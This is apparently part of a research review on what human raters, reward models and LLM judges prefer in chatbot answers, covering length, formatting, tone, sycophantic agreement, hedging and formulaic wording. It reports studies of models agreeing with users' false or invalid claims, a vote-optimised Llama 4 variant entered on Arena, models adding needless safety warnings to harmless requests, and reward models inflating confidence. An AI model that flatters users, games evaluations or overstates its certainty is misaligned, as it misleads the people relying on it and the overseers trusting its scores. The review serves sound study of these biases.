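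| The chosen answer tends to... | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| be more verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| have more structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| use more bold and italics | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |

Experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo all favoured longer, more heavily formatted answers, with experts doing so least and GPT-4-Turbo most. Crowdworkers' preference for length was almost as strong as GPT-4-Turbo's, and the larger gap was between crowdworkers and experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and language models may both rely on simpler rules than experts do. The data fit that explanation but don't test it, and even the experts clearly tended to choose the longer answer.

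In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a language model answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Five language models then judged the pairs. To find out whether the models were responding to a real advantage in readability, Soumik and one volunteer judged 30 of the pairs, with the formatting displayed as a user would see it and the order shuffled. They chose Markdown in 57% of their verdicts. On the same 30 pairs, four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

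This study of people is very small, with 60 verdicts from two annotators, one of whom designed the experiment. Even if all 60 verdicts were independent, sampling error alone would leave the true rate anywhere between about 44% and 69%. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely above the 50% expected from random choices. Soumik excluded the verdicts of a third annotator, who had picked the first answer all 30 times.

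Soumik concludes that the models' preference is bias and not a response to readability. Two people can't establish that, especially when they disagree this often. The 57% also doesn't show that people are indifferent to formatting, since it is close to the 60 votes in 100 implied by the Arena estimate, which rests on thousands of votes. Together, the results suggest that people mildly prefer formatting when the content is equal, and that several widely used LLM judges almost always favour it.

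### When length and structure help

Some raters give practical reasons for preferring formatted answers. One rater in Community Alignment asked about stops on a scenic bike tour and chose an answer with a numbered list because the list made the route easier to read and understand. Another wanted the plot of a 20-minute film and chose the most structured answer because an outline should have structure. In both cases the layout made the answer more useful, so a developer who trained the model to avoid such layouts would make it worse.

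Length can help an answer in a similar way, but two sets of pairs built by Soumik show that word count alone does not explain judges' choices. In 25 pairs, a complete answer was compared with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five language models judging the pairs chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. In another 50 pairs, a short answer was compared with a version that a language model had expanded, from 64 to 178 words on average. The expansion was not intended to improve the answer. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer far more often, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one.

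A judge who values completeness and one who simply likes long answers would make the same choices on the first set. The second set can distinguish them only if the expansion added nothing of value. Showdown's votes include both kinds of pair, so if the longer answers were better on the whole, its 67% overstates how much users liked length for its own sake.

The models in Soumik's study favoured Markdown most strongly on maths, factual questions and coding, and least on creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time on maths and factual questions but showed no overall preference on creative writing, where GPT-4o favoured prose. Each subject had only ten questions, and the judges were models rather than people, but the pattern makes sense, because numbered steps make a calculation easier to follow, whereas headings would interrupt a short story. Soumik accepts that the models may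 be responding to a real advantage on technical questions, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that their preference is a bias.

Raters don't always follow this pattern. When users in Community Alignment asked for a piece of text, such as a letter, raters on average preferred an outline or a formal template to unstructured prose, though they disagreed widely. Whether a template is the better answer may depend on whether the user plans to fill in the details or wants to send the letter right away.

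An average effect therefore depends partly on what people asked. Science, technology and education account for almost a third of the topics on Compar:IA, where many prompts come from classrooms. The same voters might well favour headings less in an arena with more requests for stories.

### Votes against the longer answer

Voters also sometimes reject long, heavily formatted answers. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected such votes to test a way of correcting reward models. It started from a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes and kept English conversations with a single prompt, no code and a clear winner. From these it selected pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. The test set, Arena-StyleConflict, is a sample of 1,000 of these pairs, with the answers left as the voters saw them.

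Five reward models agreed with the voters on 32.8% of the pairs on average, and the best of them on 50.7%. These low scores don't by themselves prove that reward models overrate length and formatting, because they partly reflect how Liu and colleagues chose the pairs. The voters had preferred the shorter answer in all 1,000. A reward model that had learned only that Arena voters favour long, formatted answers on average would choose the longer answer every time and score zero, even though what it had learned was correct. It would score 100% on a set of pairs where the longer answer had won. Measuring how far reward models exaggerate people's preference for length and formatting would require both kinds of pair, in the proportions in which they occur.

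The 1,000 votes show that voters don't always prefer longer, more heavily formatted answers. Some of these voters probably wanted something short. A person who asks how many minutes a soft-boiled egg takes may need only the number seven, with no headings. Others may have spotted a mistake in the longer answer, belonged to the minority who dislike bullet points, or voted carelessly. Liu and colleagues did not sort the votes by prompt or report what share of all votes they represent, so we can't tell how much each reason matters.

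Arena found that style affects votes on search models differently from votes in ordinary chat, which is better evidence that the effect of style depends on the request. A reward model that gives the same bonus for length and bullet points on every prompt will miss such differences, and will be wrong most often when the user wanted a short answer.

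## Do raters favour enthusiasm, warmth and agreement?

People who complain that chatbots are too nice may mean that they are too enthusiastic, too warm or too quick to agree. Suppose a user writes, "I always boil my eggs for 25 minutes, to be safe." An enthusiastic answer opens with "Great question!" and ends by wishing the user a wonderful breakfast. A warm answer shows care for the user, perhaps by sympathising with the worry about food poisoning. An agreeing answer tells the user that 25 minutes is right. An answer can agree without being warm ("Correct. 25 minutes.") or be warm while disagreeing ("I understand the worry, but eleven minutes is plenty").

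Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean flattery or agreement that goes beyond what the facts justify, and many studies of it measure a mixture of enthusiasm, warmth and agreement. Arena's voters tend to choose cheerful answers. The evidence on warmth is more limited, and how much raters like agreement depends on whether the user is right and on who the raters are.

### Cheerful tone on Arena

In April 2025 Arena extended its style adjustment to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and give the chatbot's side one of five labels. These were "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful), "positive" (friendly and supportive), "neutral" (calm and factual), "negative" (slightly dismissive or mildly critical) and "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive). The researchers told Gemini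 to ignore whether the subject itself was a happy one. They also counted emojis and fitted the regression twice, with and without the older terms for length and formatting.

| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.2381 | |
| Headers | +0.0290 | |
| Lists | +0.0201 | |
| Bold | +0.0135 | |
| Very positive tone | +0.0285 | +0.0419 |
| Positive tone | +0.0146 | +0.0262 |
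| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | +0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

If Arena rescaled these features as it did in its first analysis, the coefficients are roughly comparable. A very positive tone then counts about as much as headers, and length about eight times as much. Leaving length and formatting out of the analysis raises the coefficient for a very positive tone by almost half. Cheerful answers are evidently often long and heavily formatted too, so some of their success comes from their length and formatting.

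The emoji coefficient is slightly below zero in both versions. When two answers match in tone, length and formatting, the one with more emojis gains nothing, so adding emojis to a flat answer would probably not win votes. This doesn't show that voters dislike emojis. Zhang and colleagues had also found that people, unlike GPT-4, did not favour them. However, Gemini may have labelled some answers enthusiastic partly because they contained emojis, in which case the tone terms include part of the emojis' effect.

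Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each tone beat each of the others, without the regression's adjustments. Very positive answers beat positive ones 55% of the time, neutral ones 64% and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative.

Very negative answers beat neutral ones by 54% to 46% and mildly negative ones 65% of the time, but lost to both kinds of positive answer. The researchers attribute the wins to some users typing things like "Roast me", where they want sarcasm rather than a polite answer. Angry or sarcastic answers are probably rare, and the analysis gives no vote counts, so the 54% may be partly noise.

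None of this shows that cheerfulness makes answers win, and Chen and colleagues call their analysis observational. A dismissive answer will get the label "negative" and lose, but it may lose because it didn't help the user. A model may also sound more upbeat on questions it can answer well, and giving each model its own rating does not correct for that.

Results differ across other datasets. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that answers with an optimistic framing and no criticism won about 56 votes in 100 against equally long answers without that framing, a lead of 12 percentage points. Leaving out criticism changes what an answer says as well as how it sounds, so this is only partly a preference about tone. Reddit users instead favoured answers that stressed harms and bad consequences, although they also favoured encouragement and anecdotes over practical guidance,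 by 10 points.

Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone with jokes and exclamations. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial subjects, raters disliked that tone more than any other feature in the comparison. Findeis and colleagues likewise found that PRISM's raters preferred politer and less casual language than Arena's voters did. The difference may be because people don't want jokes and exclamations when they ask about subjects such as abortion or religion.

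### The Maverick case

After adjusting for style, tone and emojis together, xAI's Grok-3 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental fell in the Arena rankings, while Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose. The adjustment also covers length and formatting, so tone alone may not explain these changes.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the public release of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April and cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Users soon noticed that the model they could download behaved differently from the one on Arena. Within days, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of that model's battles, added the public version to the site and changed its rules for developers.

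Meta told The Verge that the version it entered in Arena was optimised for chat and was one of many it was trying out, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised models, and Meta had entered this one under its correct name. Arena ranked the public version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AINews reported.

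Findeis and colleagues ran the public model on the prompts from the published battles and measured how its answers differed from the Arena version's, using their strength scale from −1 to 1. The Arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.96 for using more bold and italics, and 0.95 for a more enthusiastic tone. Scores this high mean that it showed more of each trait in nearly every pair. It was also less formal (−0.37) and followed the requested output format slightly less strictly (−0.14). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted its frequent emoticons.

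The version of Meta's model customised for human preference was far more excitable than the one Meta released to the public. Nearly every answer combined several of its habits, so it is unknown which of them won the votes. The regression coefficients suggest that length influenced the votes more than enthusiasm did.

### Agreement with the user's views

The best-known early evidence on agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters did.

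Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters preferred it, though not always the single best. The effects were modest, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to favour truthful answers.

The researchers also tested agreement with false beliefs, since agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote two kinds of reply to each. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed as persuasively as possible. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was difficult. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions, so they had little reason to feel flattered by agreement.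 Their mistakes are therefore better evidence that a well-written falsehood is hard to spot than that people enjoy being agreed with.

Giving reasons for a correction also seems to matter. A reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with reasons above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because Sharma and colleagues selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 drafts, using the one that another reward model scored highest.

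In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined whether raters favour agreement, using data from three sources, including HH-RLHF. A language model scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses what the user said) and judged whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The table gives this gap for different kinds of claim.

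| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On moral and personal questions, HH-RLHF's raters favoured agreement by 14.7 points when the user's claim was contested, but by only 3.4 points when it was invalid. Raters who simply wanted agreement would have rewarded it about equally in both cases. Much of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF may therefore have been a preference for agreeing with users whose claims had some merit.

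Arena's voters rewarded agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. They also rewarded it more when the stakes were high, with a gap of 16.3 points compared with 7.8 when they were low. In HH-RLHF, the gap was smaller at high stakes. Arena's voters may favour agreement because they judge replies to their own opinions, the risk Lambert raised about letting the author of a prompt choose the answer. But Community Alignment's raters also started their own conversations, and they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral or personal claims.

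Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task matters, since an Arena voter may simply pick the answer they like, while a project about values may encourage raters to think harder about their own. The paired answers also differed less in Community Alignment, where they were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs. The figures for individual kinds of claim are less certain than the totals, since some may rest on little more than 100 pairs. The gaps aren't adjusted for length or tone, so an agreeable answer may have won partly because it was longer or more cheerful.

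### Experiments that vary the flattery

Votes cannot fully separate agreement from friendliness, but an experiment can vary them independently. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each dispute. Each participant read one reply, which either took their side or told them they were at fault. Both kinds of reply were written in two styles, one machine-like and the other like a close friend's, with phrases such as "I'm here for you".

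Participants rated replies that took their side about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. The friendly style had smaller effects, and it added little or nothing when the reply took the participant's side. It made people trust the model's moral character more, but mainly when the reply disagreed with them.

A second experiment, in which 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, again found a 9% difference in rated quality. One chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified and "morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may reflect a dislike of being condemned, but the experiment can't show how much because it had no neutral chatbot.

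In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. These participants were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that it had given the most useful advice. Feeling understood is closer to warmth than to agreement, so warmth may have drawn many of them.

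Flattery seems less popular when researchers measure it separately from excitement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) introduces a questionnaire that splits sycophancy into three parts. Ratings of a chatbot's excitement were associated with a favourable view of it, but ratings of its obsequiousness, or fawning, were not. Sycophancy also overlapped with empathy on this scale, so making a model more empathetic may also make it more sycophantic.

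People can even slightly prefer a less sycophantic chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some of these choices, participants consulted either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on the rating scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, and the researchers put this choice into effect for some of them.

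These differences are tiny, and the last is statistically weak. The ordinary chatbot used for comparison was already somewhat sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it and tending to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore conclude only that people did not want more sycophancy than they were already getting. Most of the tasks were also impersonal, such as dividing up an investment, and people need less reassurance for these than after falling out with a friend. The underlying model mattered more to participants than the added flattery. They rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again.

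## Do raters favour hedged answers or confident ones?

People call at least four different habits hedging, and raters respond to them differently. In a conversation about eggs, they might look like this:

- Stated uncertainty: "I think seven minutes is about right, but I'm not sure."
- Neutrality on a contested question: the user asks whether it is wrong to eat eggs from caged hens, and the chatbot sets out both sides without choosing one.
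- Safety disclaimers: the chatbot gives the cooking time, then warns about salmonella and suggests asking a doctor.
- Vagueness: "Cooking times vary, so boil the egg until it's done."

An answer can say "it depends" and still be precise. For example, separate cooking times for medium and large eggs are more precise than a single time for both. A refusal is more extreme than a hedge because it gives the user no answer, but some studies count refusals and stated uncertainty together.

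Most of the evidence on stated uncertainty contradicts the common explanation that chatbots are cautious because raters like hedging. Raters also tend to reject vague answers, although reward models don't always score them lower. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that direct, on-topic answers had a win rate 36 percentage points higher than other answers of the same length.

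### Stated uncertainty usually loses

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how an answer's assertiveness affects its ratings. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, rated their assertiveness and marked their errors. Quality and assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the deliberately cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings.

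The researchers point out that the causation could run in either direction, since good answers may sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also changed what the models said, raising the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When one cautious model was asked how to make sloe gin, a liqueur flavoured with berries, it said it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin. Raters would probably have marked this answer down whatever its tone. In a separate experiment with 900 texts, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error did.

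The errors that crowdworkers missed are better evidence that tone misleads people. Hosking and his co-authors checked a sample of the answers themselves, leaving out refusals. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers, probably in part because checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a tone. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers were often shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

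In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether raters reward confidence or punish doubt. They searched four preference datasets for phrases that strengthen a claim ("I'm certain it's...") or weaken it ("I'm not sure, maybe it's..."). Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengthening phrases. They chose texts with weakening phrases 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

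The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but don't favour emphatic certainty. However, the differences are small, and the counts don't adjust for quality, so they may partly reflect writers who know little and therefore both hedge more and write worse answers. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so humans didn't make all the choices.

A reward model trained on these datasets showed the same ordering far more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues used it to score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened openings would mean the plain one wins more than 99% of the time. But the openings were fragments with no answer in them, so the scores may be a poor guide to how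 the model would treat a hedge in a full reply.

More recent analyses mostly agree that raters prefer answers that don't express uncertainty, with some differences between groups of raters. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 percentage points lower than answers that didn't, or about 43 votes to 57. Raters also preferred direct advice to a clarifying question, by 7 points. On Reddit, definitive answers without qualifications had an 8-point advantage.

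The HH-RLHF figure covers both doubt and evasion, and raters can reject an evasive answer simply because it isn't useful. Movva and colleagues left out most questions with a correct answer, so their figures concern advice and opinion more than facts. An honest "I'm not sure" could matter most on factual questions.

Findeis and colleagues measured confidence and admissions of uncertainty separately. On their strength scale, making more confident statements scored +0.10 in Arena and acknowledging limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. The table below shows win rates converted from their kappa values, to remove the effect of how often each trait comes up. Each win rate is the approximate share of pairs won by the answer with more of the trait, counting only pairs where the answers differed in it.

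| The answer that... | Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | 41% | 48% | 53% |
| has a more avoidant tone | 17% | 41% | 49% |
| refuses to answer | 13% | 34% | 59% |
| includes more ethical considerations | 49% | 64% | 66% |

Raters favoured more confident answers in all three datasets. Admitting limits made answers clearly less popular in Arena but made little difference in PRISM and MultiPref. Much of what people dislike about hedging on Arena may be evasion, since evasive answers and refusals lost far more heavily there than answers that admitted limits. The 59% figure for refusals in MultiPref comes from only about 5% of its pairs.

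These win rates don't adjust for length, and they depend on a language model's unreliable judgments of which answers sound confident. When Findeis and colleagues had two models compare GPT-5.1-Chat's answers with GPT-4o's, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated GPT-5.1-Chat as less confident (−0.12), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it as considerably more confident (+0.44).

### People take plain statements as certain

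Raters prefer plain statements to emphatic ones, but a model that stops hedging still sounds certain, even if it never says "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants could rely on the reply or choose to look up the answer later. They relied on replies with emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings about as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

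The researchers then tested what happens when the AI's wording doesn't match its accuracy. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds, saw full answers and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on the AI. In one group, the AI sounded sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong, and participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong. Participants scored 76% in the rounds with mismatched wording and only 86% in the later ones, where the wording was reliable again.

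Too much doubt did less lasting damage than too much confidence. One group saw five early answers that were hesitant but correct, and its participants scored 66% in the mismatched rounds and then 98% once the wording was reliable. The groups were small and the questions deliberately obscure, so people had little besides the wording to go on. Someone who already knew something about the subject would depend on the wording less.

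### When caution wins

Raters often prefer neutrality on contested questions. In PRISM's conversations about controversial subjects, Movva and colleagues found that a neutral, formal tone without partisan language raised an answer's win rate by 9 percentage points, while definitive opinions lowered it by 8. But answers that declined to express any opinion lost 14 points, and answers that gave substantive information about abortion gained 11. Raters wanted the model to discuss the subject without pushing one side.

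The penalty for definitive opinions in PRISM seems to conflict with the 61% win rate for more confident answers in the same dataset. The two findings are compatible if raters like firm statements of fact but dislike firm opinions, since an answer can state firmly what a law says and stay neutral on whether the law is right. Neither study tested this explanation, and differences in answer length may account for some of the gap, because only Movva and colleagues adjusted for length.

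Qualifying an answer can also make it more accurate. One rater in Community Alignment compared answers about the language level that different jobs require. The rater chose the one that said an intermediate level was enough for most positions but senior or research roles might need an advanced one, and thought another answer was too strict. Across the whole dataset, making an answer depend on the user's circumstances changed its win rate by only 1 point, so raters apparently had no general preference for or against this kind of hedge.

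Raters can also favour caution when a request is dangerous. In HH-RLHF, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower than refusals. In Arena, by contrast, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found in that dataset. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

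HH stands for "helpful and harmless", and raters asked to value harmlessness would probably favour refusals of dangerous requests. Arena's voters judge by whatever standard they like. This difference in instructions may explain the results, but the people, prompts and answers differed too. Researchers would have to measure the effect of instructions by giving the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters and telling only one group to put harmlessness first.

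There is less evidence about safety disclaimers attached to otherwise helpful answers. The closest measure is ethical considerations, in the table above. Answers with more of these were more likely to win in PRISM and MultiPref, but no more or less likely to win in Arena. Ethical considerations may be a large part of a good answer about euthanasia, though, so raters who favour them there may not want a salmonella warning in an egg recipe.

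### LLM judges point both ways

LLM judges sometimes favour hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) examined VLFeedback, a dataset of answers to questions about images in which language models labelled the preferences. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones, and 1.85 times as many uses of "appears to be". A model trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization produced 2.3 times as many hedges as it had before.

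The counts alone don't show that the judges chose answers because they were hedged. Longer answers have more room for hedges, and a word like "suggesting" often introduces an extra observation, as in "he is smiling, suggesting that he is happy".

To test the judges more directly, Liang and colleagues added hedges and stock phrases such as "Based on the visual information in the image" to 96 answers without changing the underlying claims. Three LLM judges raised their average scores by about 0.2 points and flagged one to three fewer answers for describing something that wasn't in the image. Because the researchers added both at once, we can't tell how much of the gain came from hedging. But a hedge weakens a claim, so a judge checking for invented objects might reasonably treat "there appears to be a dog" more leniently than "there is a dog".

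With text alone, LLM judges tend to favour assertiveness. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers that people had already judged. A language model rewrote the worse answer to sound more assertive and the better one to sound less so, and another model checked that the better answer was still better. After the rewriting, 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's originally correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 68.4% for Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for judging. For seven reward models, the share ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%.

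Whether an LLM judge favours hedging seems to depend on the task and the judge. Neither study collected new human choices, and the VLFeedback result in particular is not evidence that people like hedged answers.

### How training can produce both overconfidence and excessive caveats

A chatbot can be overconfident about facts and still add needless warnings to a harmless answer. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers rated Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, as more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. The researchers call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many ways besides their training on preferences. But when they asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, it warned that the activity might be illegal and the ingredients toxic, and advised against trying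 without proper knowledge. Command, a model from Cohere, just gave a recipe.

Mixed preference data may explain how a model can be both overcautious and overconfident. Suppose a developer pools two sets of comparisons. In one, raters judge everyday questions and choose "seven minutes" over "I think about seven minutes". In the other, they judge dangerous requests and choose refusals and warnings over instructions. A reward model could correctly learn to score doubt low on everyday questions and caution high on dangerous requests, but still misclassify some prompts. A question about making sloe gin involves alcohol and home production, so the reward model may treat it as dangerous and favour warnings. A difficult question about a capital city looks like an everyday one, so a plain guess scores better than an admission of doubt.

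Pooling datasets can also combine opposite judgements about the same behaviour. The win rates imply that a refusal would get about 57 of every 100 votes in HH-RLHF and 34 or 35 in Arena. If a developer mixed equal numbers of such pairs from each dataset and the reward model couldn't distinguish them, it would learn that refusals win about 46% of the time, which matches neither group's preference. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in a mixture may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways.

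Movva and colleagues trained reward models on Arena votes to test how much labels about refusals matter. The model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. Reversing up to 1,000 labels in which voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other abilities. Changing the labels can therefore make a reward model much more or much less cautious, even when the prompts and answers stay the same.

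Evidence of a bias towards confidence comes from both reward models and policies. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line to each answer rating its confidence from 0 to 10. Between two copies of the same answer, reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher number, even when the answer was bad. Training data for reward models seldom include such numbers, so raters probably didn't teach this preference directly. The reward models may have extended a more general preference for confident wording.

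Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the trained models gave mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions gave a wider range.

They then tested whether the reward model was responsible by training a new policy with one adjusted to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On a set of maths problems, the average gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 points smaller than after standard training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Asking for confidence scores during training without adjusting the reward model worked less well. This is good evidence that reward models contribute to numerical overconfidence, though a model that gives lower confidence scores won't necessarily use more phrases like "I'm not sure".

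The evidence on verbal hedges is less direct. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more weakening than strengthening phrases before RLHF, while the versions trained with RLHF used more strengthening phrases. They compared finished models, so other changes between versions could have contributed. The VLFeedback experiment found that one model hedged more after training than before, which suggests that preference training can increase or reduce verbal hedging depending on the labels.

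The claim that mixing such data makes a single model both overconfident and too cautious is still an inference. To test it directly, researchers could train three copies of one model, one on the everyday comparisons, one on the safety comparisons and one on a mixture of the two. They could then count each copy's confident errors on difficult factual questions and needless warnings on harmless requests. If the claim is right, only the copy trained on the mixture should show a marked increase in both.

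## Do raters favour formulaic wording?

Wording is formulaic when the same words, phrases or sentence patterns recur whatever the subject. A formulaic answer to the egg question might open with "Boiling an egg isn't just about time, it's about precision", call the choice of yolk "nuanced" and close by promising that the perfect egg is within reach. A rater who reads this once may find it polished. Raters seem to slightly favour some formulaic wording, but much of the formulaic wording in models' answers has other sources, including the example answers that models learn to imitate before preference training.

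### What repeats, and how often

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched medical abstracts for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause such as a new disease. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept only the words that it used significantly more often than the human authors had. This left 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores".

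In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did something similar for the phrase "rather than" in papers from their own field, natural language processing (NLP).

| Wording | Texts | Earlier uses per million words | Later uses per million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delves" | Medical abstracts, 2020 and 2024 | 0.21 | 14.38 |
| "intricate" | Medical abstracts, 2020 and 2024 | 6.22 | 44.22 |
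| "underscores" | Medical abstracts, 2020 and 2024 | 4.50 | 45.19 |
| "rather than" | NLP papers, 2019 and 2026 | 134 | 993 |

People wrote all these texts, though many presumably had help from a chatbot. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had models write whole papers from real titles and abstracts, GPT-6-sol used "rather than" in every paper, about 2,000 times per million words.

"Rather than" is ordinary English, and most uses are harmless. Two of the researchers, judging sentences without knowing their source, found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. Counting uses therefore can't separate a habit from a useful phrase. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. For 307 of these uses, they checked whether anything in the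 context had suggested X and whether rejecting X told the reader anything new. By this test, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, compared with a third of 33 human uses. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won", but because of two decades of effort, although nobody had said the title was only about winning.

Model-written stories also have stock phrases. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) lists the most common four-word phrases in two collections of these stories. In one, "once upon a time" has a frequency of 59%, and "from that day on", which often introduces an ending, has a frequency of 10%. In the other, the most common phrase is "took a deep breath", at 7%. The list includes no human stories for comparison, and people also begin fairy tales with "once upon a time". *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024)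 found odder repetitions in the output of all three models it examined, such as "hung in the air" and a sense of unease in the pit of someone's stomach.

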